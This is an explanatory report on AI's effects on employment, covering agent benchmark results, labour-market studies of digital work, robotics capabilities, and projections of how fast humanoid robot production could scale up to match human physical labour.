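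Part of the reason is that a freelance project may require a video, a 3D model and a set of drawings that all agree with each other, and one missing file can make the whole project fail. In an early analysis of failed projects, 46% were of poor quality, about 36% were incomplete and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views. The index also contains many projects that need design, 3D or video software, and operating these programs is still one of the things agents do worst. GDPval's tasks are closer to the documents and analyses that language models handle well.

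Neither test measures whether AI could hold down a job. The Remote Labor Index excludes work with direct client contact, such as tutoring and customer service, and work that clients can judge only after a long time. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI that scores higher on both tests to be more useful in practice. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could do a whole digital profession. The same applies to APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the top scorer, at 75.5%.

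Epoch AI tried to get round this by testing models on its own office work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI's staff held them to the standard they expect of each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, meeting about two-thirds of the requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next month's models also fell short of the standard for an employee. A report missing a third of its requirements would not be ready to publish, but as a draft it could still save its author hours.

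AI also seems to be improving across many kinds of task at once. In Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues' *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. The researchers found little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few tasks. If this pattern continues, most office workers should see AI getting better at their work before it can replace them, but few kinds of text-based work will stay out of its reach.

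### What has happened to jobs

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In a survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, 46% of the American adults who responded were using language models at work by the summer of 2025.

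Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on whom researchers survey. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, reports that 78% of firms in an international survey of executives use AI, while the World Bank finds 42.7% of firms in the United States and 23.4% of formal firms in India. Both surveys count any use of AI, so these rates measure how widely it has spread but not how much work it does. The executives estimated that AI had added only 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over three years, and they reported almost no net effect on employment.

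Some occupations have nevertheless lost many jobs. In November 2024, BLS named 18 that it expected AI to affect. From May 2024 to May 2025, employment in the group fell by 0.2% while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. That was a net loss of about 20,000 jobs out of 10 million. But the group included medical secretaries and assistants, whose numbers grew with the health-care boom and offset losses elsewhere in the group. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6%, its second annual decline in a row. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%.

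These losses cannot all be due to AI. BLS chose the occupations because it expected trouble there, and companies were already replacing some of the work with older technology such as automated phone menus. Some of the declines were also very large given that AI had been widely available for less than three years. Employment of credit authorisers, checkers and clerks, for example, fell by 26.2% between May 2022 and May 2025.

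Projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) imply that the losses will slow sharply. TechInformed reports that BLS expects customer service employment to fall by 141,800 between 2025 and 2035, only slightly more than it fell in the year to May 2025. BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projected that the number of credit authorisers and similar clerks would fall by only 6.2% over a decade, and that the number of sales engineers would grow by 5.5%, although it had fallen by 13.2% in three years.

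The projections are weak evidence that AI's effects will stay small, because they largely assume it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the method assumes technology will progress at its historical pace, with cautious adjustments where there is convincing evidence of a change. According to The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026), more than 100 of the 206 occupations very highly exposed to AI have median pay of at least $75,000 and should keep growing to 2035, but this forecast also depends on AI behaving like earlier technologies.

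The clearest sign so far that AI is affecting employment is among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it, and pay changed little.

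A general hiring slowdown would also hit young workers first, but it would not easily explain why exposed occupations did worse than others within the same firm. The result also holds without technology companies and without occupations that can be done remotely. This counts against a simple version of digital-first automation, in which remote jobs should account for most of the effect. Perhaps employers cut junior posts wherever AI can do a trainee's share of the work, even if the rest of the job must be done at a workplace.

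Remote work seems to make it easier for firms to adopt AI. Schubert (2025), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied nearly all online job adverts in the United States from 2010 to September 2024. Because technically advanced firms might favour both remote work and AI, Schubert used pressures that pushed firms towards remote work for other reasons, such as long local commutes and competition for staff from firms that offered it. A remote share 10 percentage points higher caused firms to increase their hiring for generative AI skills by at least 0.6 percentage points by 2024. Firms that had gone remote had already invested in data systems and technical staff, which made AI cheaper to introduce.

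AI then reduced the demand for remote workers. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the tenth of firms most exposed to generative AI cut their remote hiring by about 19%, compared with a weighted mix of firms that had previously followed similar trends. They advertised fewer jobs of every kind, but remote jobs fell disproportionately. Schubert suggests that the tasks left after automation need more judgement and more help from managers, and that this help is easier to give in person. Many companies were calling staff back to the office anyway, although the comparison should remove much of that effect. Job adverts also show whom firms want to hire, which may differ from whom they do hire.

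Other studies find harm to pay rather than employment, or no harm. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of how people use Claude. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. The estimated fall was 24.3% for service workers, while the highest earners saw no significant effect. The employment result is consistent with the payroll study, since an occupation's total employment can hold steady while firms hire fewer 22-year-olds, but the two studies disagree about pay. The 24.3% fall also looks too large for AI to have caused in so short a time. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could produce a similar pattern.

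An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Some exposed jobs are growing, at least for men. Smith (2026) attributes most of the difference between the sexes to workers without a bachelor's degree in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*. Office support may be part of the explanation, because it employs many women and BLS projects that it will lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other major occupational group.

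The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects, so freelancers might be the first to suffer. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between services and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit if people think AI creates work, and larger AI projects do little for freelancers whose own speciality is disappearing. But the finding suggests that clients are spending some of what they save on more ambitious projects.

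The evidence so far is consistent with AI having slowed the hiring of beginners and probably sped up the decline in customer service jobs, with effects too small to show clearly in total employment. Most of this evidence predates the models that did best on the Remote Labor Index. The payroll records end in September 2025, and Schubert's job adverts end a year earlier.

### Why replacement lags behind capability

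Test scores make AI look more ready for work than it is. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers often design tests to show progress over earlier AI, not to compare AI with people. Researchers also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

Reliability is another obstacle. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote, compares two agents with 70% accuracy. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a firm can give it those tasks and keep people for the rest. If it fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, someone has to check all its work. Most tests give both agents the same score. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose steeply, but their reliability, measured by things such as consistency and whether an agent could tell that it had made a mistake,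 improved by only five to ten percentage points.

Even a reliable agent may do only part of the job. The keynote divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something that works in the customer's systems and that somebody can take responsibility for. Coding was only about a third of the work before AI. If AI cut coding time to zero, a project would still take two-thirds as long, so output per engineer would rise by at most 50%.

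Jobs outside software often involve more work away from a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but says that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

Making work cheaper can also increase demand for it. AI as Normal Technology cites cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. In a closer parallel, employment of translators has stayed roughly stable although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, because there is almost no limit to what people might want translated. But higher demand sustains employment only while people are still needed for part of the task. If software could have done the rest of the tellers' work, banks would have opened the extra branches without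 them. Demand also does not always grow enough to preserve jobs, as the fall in the number of accounting clerks shows.

Finally, firms take time to reorganise. The keynote compares AI with electric power, which did little for factories until owners rearranged them around it, and predicts that a similar reorganisation of office work will take decades. It may happen faster, because a factory owner had to replace machinery and move walls, whereas a firm that already sends out instructions and receives finished work online has much less to change. This is why Schubert's result matters in practice. And if agents learn to work out what a customer wants and to test what they deliver, firms will have less reason to reorganise around people.

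How soon AI replaces someone may therefore depend on whether that person decides what needs doing. A freelancer works from a brief, after the client has decided what the work is for. Similarly, someone senior usually defines a junior employee's tasks and checks the results. If AI is worst at making decisions and taking responsibility, it should replace freelancers and junior employees first, which would fit the fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds. Employers would also have a problem later, because most people learn to make those decisions in junior jobs.

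## Which physical tasks could robots take over, and which would resist?

If software took over every task that people can do from home, about two-thirds of American job tasks would be left. Robots are much closer to doing some of the remaining physical tasks than others. Driverless trucks are increasingly common in mining, for example, while rewiring an old house still takes an electrician.

### The labour needed to build more machines

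Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, sorts physical work by asking what labour an economy would need if it mainly made more machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, though Binder does not think today's systems are close to that. He starts from the US government's 2017 input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. In the resulting model, an economy growing as fast as possible would mostly produce machinery, materials, energy and factories.

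Binder then split the jobs in this economy into the work activities that O*NET lists, and weighted each activity by the number of people who do it. Over half of the labour doesn't require a body, because it consists of routine data collection, paperwork and coordination that someone could do remotely, plus some tasks that nobody would need to do.

| Kind of work | Share of labour | Example | What could replace the worker |
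|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-doable or unnecessary | 53% | Plant paperwork | Software |
| Operating machines | 6% | Working a crane | Sensors, with AI at the controls |
| Perception | 8% | Reading a gauge | Fixed sensors, or a drone carrying them |
| Hands-on work in factories | 17% | Packing goods of different shapes | Robot arms and grippers |
| Hands-on work in the field | 11% | Bolting a steel frame | Rugged mobile machines with arms |
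| Hands-on installation and repair | 6% | Replacing a part in a cramped cabinet | Roughly human-shaped robots |

The last three rows give rounded shares of the 33% of labour that needs movement and dexterity. About half of that labour is in factories, 32% is outdoors and 18% is in installation, maintenance and repair.

A crane operator supplies only eyesight and control signals, so an AI with human-like abilities could take over once somebody fitted the crane with sensors. People need at most a few thousand hours to master even the hardest machines. Hands-on factory work should be the next easiest, because engineers can design the building, the equipment and the flow of parts to prevent surprises. Field work is harder because of weather and uneven ground. Repair is harder still, since every breakdown is a little different and the repairer has to work around whatever is already there.

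The shares depend on how Binder classified each activity. The categories describe what a machine would need, not whether such a machine exists. For construction, he argues generally that the remaining manual work is coarse and heavy, but he did not grade each task.

### What changes when care and cooking count

Binder's breakdown leaves out much of today's economy, including the work of waiters, doctors, babysitters, care workers, teachers and lawyers, because building robots doesn't require it. The breakdown is useful for judging whether industry could run without workers, but much less useful for estimating how many people would still have jobs.

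Adding services back does not obviously increase the physical share of work. Operating machines, perception and hands-on tasks make up about 47% of labour in Binder's industrial economy, and Anthropic's figures imply that physical tasks take up about 45% of working time in the whole economy. The two estimates use different methods, so their closeness may be a coincidence. The kind of physical work changes more. A factory owner can move a conveyor to suit a robot, but a care worker has to wash a patient who is frightened or in pain, in a bathroom somebody else designed, where a mistake can injure the patient rather than spoil a part.

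Services also include many tasks that require someone in the room but little manual skill, such as comforting a child or keeping order in a class. Better grippers would not help robots much with these. Binder expects robots to be able to cook and clean, but he accepts that people may still want other people to do some jobs, like babysitting and singing.

Some of the omitted jobs are growing. Nordqvist reports that US projections show demand rising to 2035 for home care aides and cooks, as well as electricians. Like the official projections for office jobs, these are weak evidence of what new machines will be able to do.

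### What robots can do without a person steering

Videos often make robots look more capable than they are. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO, a humanoid robot made by the company 1X, it loaded a dishwasher, fetched a bottle from a fridge and folded laundry, but a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it. Teleoperation shows that a robot's body can do a chore, but not that software could control the body well enough to do it. Even when a robot works by itself, its makers may have filmed it in the only setting it can handle. A robot that folds a red T-shirt on a low black table may still fail with a blue one on a bed.

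Machines that do paid work every day with nobody at the controls are much better evidence, and the most impressive are vehicles. Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten US cities and have covered hundreds of millions of kilometres. Komatsu and Caterpillar make driverless haul trucks for mines, and Built Robotics runs excavators and pile-drivers without operators on construction sites. Automated cranes move steel and stack containers. But all these machines work under limited conditions. Waymo, for example, has to map each new city and adapt its software before carrying passengers there.

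Warehouses have come almost as far. Amazon uses more than a million robots, and many now find their own way among the staff instead of working behind fences. These robots mostly move things from one place to another. Picking a part out of a jumbled bin or packing goods of different shapes is harder, and in factories people still do most of that work. The millions of industrial arms in use are stronger and more precise than a human arm, but most repeat movements an engineer programmed in advance. They pay off only where a factory makes large numbers of nearly identical things.

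Robots are improving quickly at handling varied objects. Developers usually train a model to imitate recordings of people steering a robot through a task many times. Large models are too slow to adjust a grip many times a second, so Physical Intelligence, Google and Figure have built systems that combine a model's general reasoning about the scene with fast motor control. By August 2026, according to Binder, robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

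In 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots, published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", an informal test made up of manipulation tasks he thought were beyond existing systems. Within months, Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them using cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder set, which no robot has completed. A company's demonstration shows that its robot can do a task but not how often it fails, which an employer needs to know.

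Humanoid robots are further from everyday usefulness than robotic vehicles or arms. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra says manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, but that these are not very useful currently. The robots are already fairly cheap, with Unitree's child-sized G1 selling for around $13,500. They can do light household chores slowly and clumsily, but their makers have not shown them using power tools or digging.

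Lee thinks most employers have little reason to buy a humanoid robot. A simpler machine can often do 90% of a task at lower cost, and a person can put a box of parts next to it so it doesn't need legs. On this view, the humanoid has to compete with a cheap robot and a human helper together, which is harder than competing with the human alone.

Even robots that work may spread slowly. About six years before the conversation, Lee watched Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They seemed to work, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. Starship has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

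### Does a robot need a human hand?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, thinks investors in humanoid robots are wasting their money. He calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argues at length that these robots will not become dexterous however many billions of dollars their backers spend on training them.

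Brooks bases his objection on touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to pressure, stretching and vibration, and people constantly rely on them to adjust their grip. Most robot training uses recordings of what a camera saw and how the joints moved. If the skill depends on sensations that nobody recorded, more such recordings will not teach it. This is a stronger objection than a general shortage of data, which better simulators or more operators could fix.

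However, robots might be able to use other senses. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, mentions that self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes by adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a broad range of handling tasks.

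Binder's main reply is that most industrial work does not need a human-like hand. Binder points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People with anaesthetised fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can still lift a full glass without spilling it. Some people born without arms have learned to fly planes with their feet. In each case, intelligence and practice make up for limited dexterity or touch, and Binder expects AGI to have plenty of both.

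The analogy is weaker than it looks, because someone with a split hook can feel the load through the cable and shoulder harness that work it, and has a lifetime's experience of how objects behave. But it shows that a task people normally do with sensitive fingers may not require them.

Engineers can also change tasks so that they require less dexterity. Production demands so much of it today partly because it was designed for human hands. A robot doesn't need to grip a welding torch, because engineers can bolt the torch to its arm. Automatic screwdriving stations don't need fingertips to detect a crossed thread, because they measure the resistance to turning. Instead of pressing a flexible gasket into place, a robot can lay down a bead of sealant. Designers can also add pins that guide two parts into position, and connectors that a machine can join.

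Brooks and Binder disagree less than they appear to. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people. Binder also expects machines of many shapes. Humanoids may well fail to learn human dexterity, and factories may still automate most of their manual work. The disagreement matters more in homes and hospitals, where a robot has to work with people as they are and its owner often cannot afford to redesign the building.

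Cotra suspects that software holds humanoid robots back more than hardware does, as it did with self-driving cars, while Lee gives more weight to hands, batteries and wear. A prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days falls far short of a human body, which heals its own cuts and can work for decades. Teleoperation can partly settle such disputes, because if a robot does a job well under human control, its hardware must be good enough for that job. A poor result is weaker evidence, because the operator's headset and controls may be at fault.

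### Cables, blind spaces and old equipment

Some hands-on tasks, such as handling flexible cables, would probably resist automation even if AI could already do all digital work. Unlike a steel bracket, a cable bends and twists in ways that are hard to predict when a robot picks it up. Factories still assemble wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through cars and other machines, mostly by hand. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires, but none can route a complete harness, and laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps. Almost every harness design is different, and cheap labour has given firms little reason to develop a machine for the job.

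Work done by feel, out of sight, may resist automation even longer. A mechanic can reach behind a flange or into a cabinet and join a connector without seeing it, because they can feel where it is and whether it has clicked into place. Brooks's objection is hardest to avoid here, because today's grippers have almost no sense of touch and there may be no room for a camera to make up for it.

Repairing old equipment can combine both problems. It may also take a lot of force, and a person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free. A robot could brace itself by clamping onto the equipment's frame, if the frame has a suitable place. Binder thinks capable AI would help a lot with diagnosis, because recognising a fault mostly takes reasoning. It would help less with physical work such as loosening a rusted bolt behind a pipe.

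Much of this work could disappear as owners replace their equipment. Factories already build and test whole power rooms, then ship them as single units. Airlines and data centres commonly swap out a failed module and repair it later on a bench, where a robot would have light and space. If designers laid out cable runs for machines, nobody would have to thread wire through conduit. But an electrician spends much of the day in buildings that already exist. Autonomous trenching machines exist, so a robot could dig the trench for a new electricity supply fairly soon. Pulling cable through the walls of a hundred-year-old house might still need people for much longer.

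Binder guesses that if engineers tried to automate every task in his industrial economy today, they would fail on a few per cent and could automate a larger portion only awkwardly. He argues that the remaining tasks would do little to limit production. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had lost the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

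Distance could increase the number of people needed. Lee points out that much of the remaining work would be scattered across mines, forests, crawl spaces and telephone poles. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would have to be there for the other 1%. One person could tend 20 machines in the same building, but not if they were on different mountains and breakdowns were urgent. Lee is unsure whether the total would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

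Some of these people could work without a trade. Lee accepts that an AI could direct untrained workers through cameras and earpieces long before robots could replace them. The AI would diagnose the problem and give instructions, which the worker would carry out using their hands and sense of touch. A task can therefore still require a person when it no longer requires a skilled worker such as an electrician.

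### Why the OECD still puts manual jobs at risk

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) does not treat manual work as safe from automation. Its *AI and work* estimates that about 28% of jobs in member countries, which are mostly wealthy, are in the occupations at highest risk, and says the workers whose skills are easiest to automate are mostly low-skilled, young and male.

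The OECD reached a similar conclusion about manual jobs in a 2026 report, according to CBINEWS's *研究报告：体力劳动也无法免疫AI冲击* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article. The OECD names construction, mining, farming, fishing, forestry, manufacturing and moving materials as high-risk fields. It considers work that needs non-routine thinking, social skills or creativity safer. Yet the article also lists cleaners, farm labourers, kitchen assistants and porters among the jobs that AI affects least. Farm work appears on both lists, probably because the high-risk list covers all automation, including robots, while the low-risk list mainly concerns AI that works with language.

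A newer OECD measure compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires in nine areas, including language, problem-solving, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence (Digital Watch, *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*). A smaller gap means that current AI is closer to meeting the occupation's requirements. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* notes that a data entry keyer and a warehouse worker may both count as highly exposed, although different technologies threaten them.

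*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) finds AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work, as digital-first automation would suggest. AI is furthest from occupations that require judgement in context, an understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility, although managers can do much of that work through a computer. Some other occupations are more exposed to robotics and machine vision than to language systems. This is evidence against the idea that machines will finish the digital jobs before starting on the physical ones. The pattern looks more like the older division between routine and non-routine work.

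The OECD's results partly depend on how it rates AI's abilities. Frey and Osborne also expected originality to protect jobs, but language models then became good at writing and programming. If AI's judgement improves quickly, occupations that depend on judgement could become more exposed even if robotics does not improve. The measure compares abilities, so it cannot show whether a robot that meets the requirements of a kitchen job would be affordable or would keep working after a year of grease and steam. The OECD does not present the measure as a forecast of job losses.

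*What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, an earlier OECD study (Lassébie and Quintini, 2022), found that only 18 to 27% of the skills and abilities in the highest-risk jobs were highly automatable, which leaves much of each job to people or to later technology. OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on 2026 surveys in 14 countries, finds that few firms say AI has so far played a major part in cutting staff, although the risk appears larger for low-skilled workers and those early in their careers.

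Employment forecasts also include losses and growth in both digital and physical work. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. It forecasts losses mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transport and logistics, and much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management. Construction is also on the OECD's high-risk list, but a growing industry can automate many of its tasks and still hire. Transport has less protection, and some drivers could lose their jobs to machines before many lawyers do, because driving is one of the few physical tasks that machines already do by themselves on ordinary city streets.

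## How long could the gap between digital and physical automation last?

Even if a robot could do everything an electrician does, most electricians would still have work until factories had built many copies of it. How long the gap lasts depends on how quickly engineers can make robots that do the work, factories can build enough of them, and customers can put them to use. These stages can overlap, since factories can expand while robots are still improving.

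### When the interval would begin

The gap begins when AI can do most digital work, whether or not firms let it. Judging by freelance projects, the gap had not begun by November 2026, when the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed at more than half of them.

Forecasts of the starting date depend heavily on the definition. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder is an early marker, because software is only one kind of digital work. Ajeya Cotra uses a stricter test for AI research, in which the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of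 its speed. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she warns that when forecasts are only a few years out, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median.

The gap between digital and physical automation would probably be shorter if AI took longer to master digital work. Robot makers are already expanding, so if AI reached that point in the mid-2030s, more robots would be in service and more factories would be able to build them.

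### Making robots able

This first delay could be short if an AI that can do all digital work can also control a robot. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. But a robot could meet that description and still make too many mistakes to work in a restaurant.

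The last improvements in reliability are the hardest to predict. In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier, and that nobody could tell from this how long reaching 99.99% would take. Even once there is a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots.

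### Making enough of them

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask how quickly factories could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They start from production in 2025 and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, without help from superhuman AI.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
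|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. Doubling is easier from a few hundred machines than from half a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity. Growth in 2026 has been only a little slower than that trend. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projected over 50,000 shipments for the year, about three times the 2025 total, whereas doubling every six months would give four times. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports the firm's later count of more than 38,000 humanoids shipped from January to September.

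Few humanoid robots are replacing workers yet. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection and research, and only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. The shipment counts are uncertain. Counterpoint Research counted 22,000 humanoids shipped in that half-year, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports 19,100.

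Denain and Rivière look mainly at wars to estimate what a surge in demand would do. US fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks it rose from 1.32 to 1.91, a factor of 1.4. Some other cases fall outside this range. American synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, while the war in Ukraine raised the yearly multiple for small piloted drones only from 1.11 to 1.32.

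They then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. Multiplying that growth by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year, which would bring production to roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Factories and parts would probably keep it below that. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money isn't a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes more than two years, although a firm can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would take about 40,000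 people to build those plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, which is not many for a large industry.

The component in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so that a small electric motor can lift a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. Suppliers' current plans would roughly quadruple output by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times, because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking. Dexterous hands would worsen the shortage. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

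Denain and Rivière judge that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures are below the wartime range because much of 2028 would be spent building capacity.

All of them depend on the surge. For demand to take off at the end of 2027, robots would have to become broadly useful within about a year. Market researchers who expect steadier growth forecast far fewer robots. IDC (2026) expects shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, while Omdia thinks they could pass a million a year by the early 2030s (Fortune, 2026).

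Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a much higher estimate, based on the weight of the world's cars. Carmakers produce about 90 million vehicles a year at 1,500 kg each. If converted car plants could make half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would produce more than 800 million a year, and Todd thinks reaching that output might take less than five years. But weight is a poor guide, because a billion humanoids a year would need about 2,000 times today's output of planetary reducers. One of Todd's readers objected that cars are simple compared with machines that have so many fine joints, and estimated that going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Todd accepts that scaling up would take much longer without the car plants, since going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years even if output doubles every year.

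### How soon robots could match human labour

A rough calculation turns these production rates into dates. Suppose factories make 10 million robots in 2030, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible, and then double their output every year. The other assumptions are as follows.

- Each robot works day and night and so replaces three workers' hours, the allowance made in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).
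- The United States has 160 million workers who spend 45% of their time on physical tasks, equivalent to 72 million people doing nothing else.
- The world has 3.6 billion workers who spend two-thirds of their time on physical tasks, equivalent to 2.4 billion people.
- Robots can do all of this work, do not wear out, and go to work as soon as they leave the factory. For the American figure, every robot goes to the United States.

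Matching American physical labour would then take 24 million robots, and matching the world's would take 800 million. The total built after $n$ years, in millions, is

$$10 \times (2^n - 1)$$

After two years this comes to 30 million, so robots would pass the American requirement late in 2031. It comes to 630 million after six years and 1,270 million after seven, so they would pass the world requirement during 2036. The dates could slip by up to a year, because factories reach Denain and Rivière's rate only at the end of 2030. Robots would match American labour four to five years after a surge in demand at the end of 2027, and the world's labour about nine years after it.

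Slower growth makes a large difference to the world figure and almost none to the American one.

| Output doubles every | Years of production to match US labour | Years to match world labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| 3 years | 2.1 | 13.3 |

The American figure hardly changes because factories making 10 million robots a year would match American labour in 2.4 years even without growing. It depends much more on the starting rate and on where the robots go. If production started at 2 million a year and doubled annually, robots would match American labour in 3.7 years and the world's in 8.6. If it started at IDC's figure of 510,000, those times would be 5.6 and 10.6 years. If only a quarter of the robots went to the United States, the first result in the table would rise from 1.8 years to 3.4.

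Robots that needed long breaks for charging and repair might replace only one worker each, which would raise the yearly-doubling results to 3.0 and 7.9 years. Wear matters more when growth is slow. If every robot lasted three years, the world figure would hardly change with yearly doubling, but it would rise from about 13 to 16 years with doubling every three years.

Even then, people might still be doing physical work. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If people kept working alongside the robots, total physical output would have doubled by the dates in the table, and the robots would be producing half of it. The interval ends at roughly that point.

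### Building the rest of the economy

Robots also need factories, metal and electricity. Binder models this wider build-out in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, on the assumption that AI and robots can already replace every worker. A simple version shows why it would be fast. Investors put a fraction $f$ of national income into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate $g$. If it takes $v$ dollars of capital to produce a dollar of yearly output, the automated sector matches the rest of the economy after

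$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gv}{f}\right)$$

years. Investing 13% of national income, about what Americans now put into buildings and equipment, gives a time of around five years. Investing only 0.1% still gives about twelve, because $f$ appears inside a logarithm.

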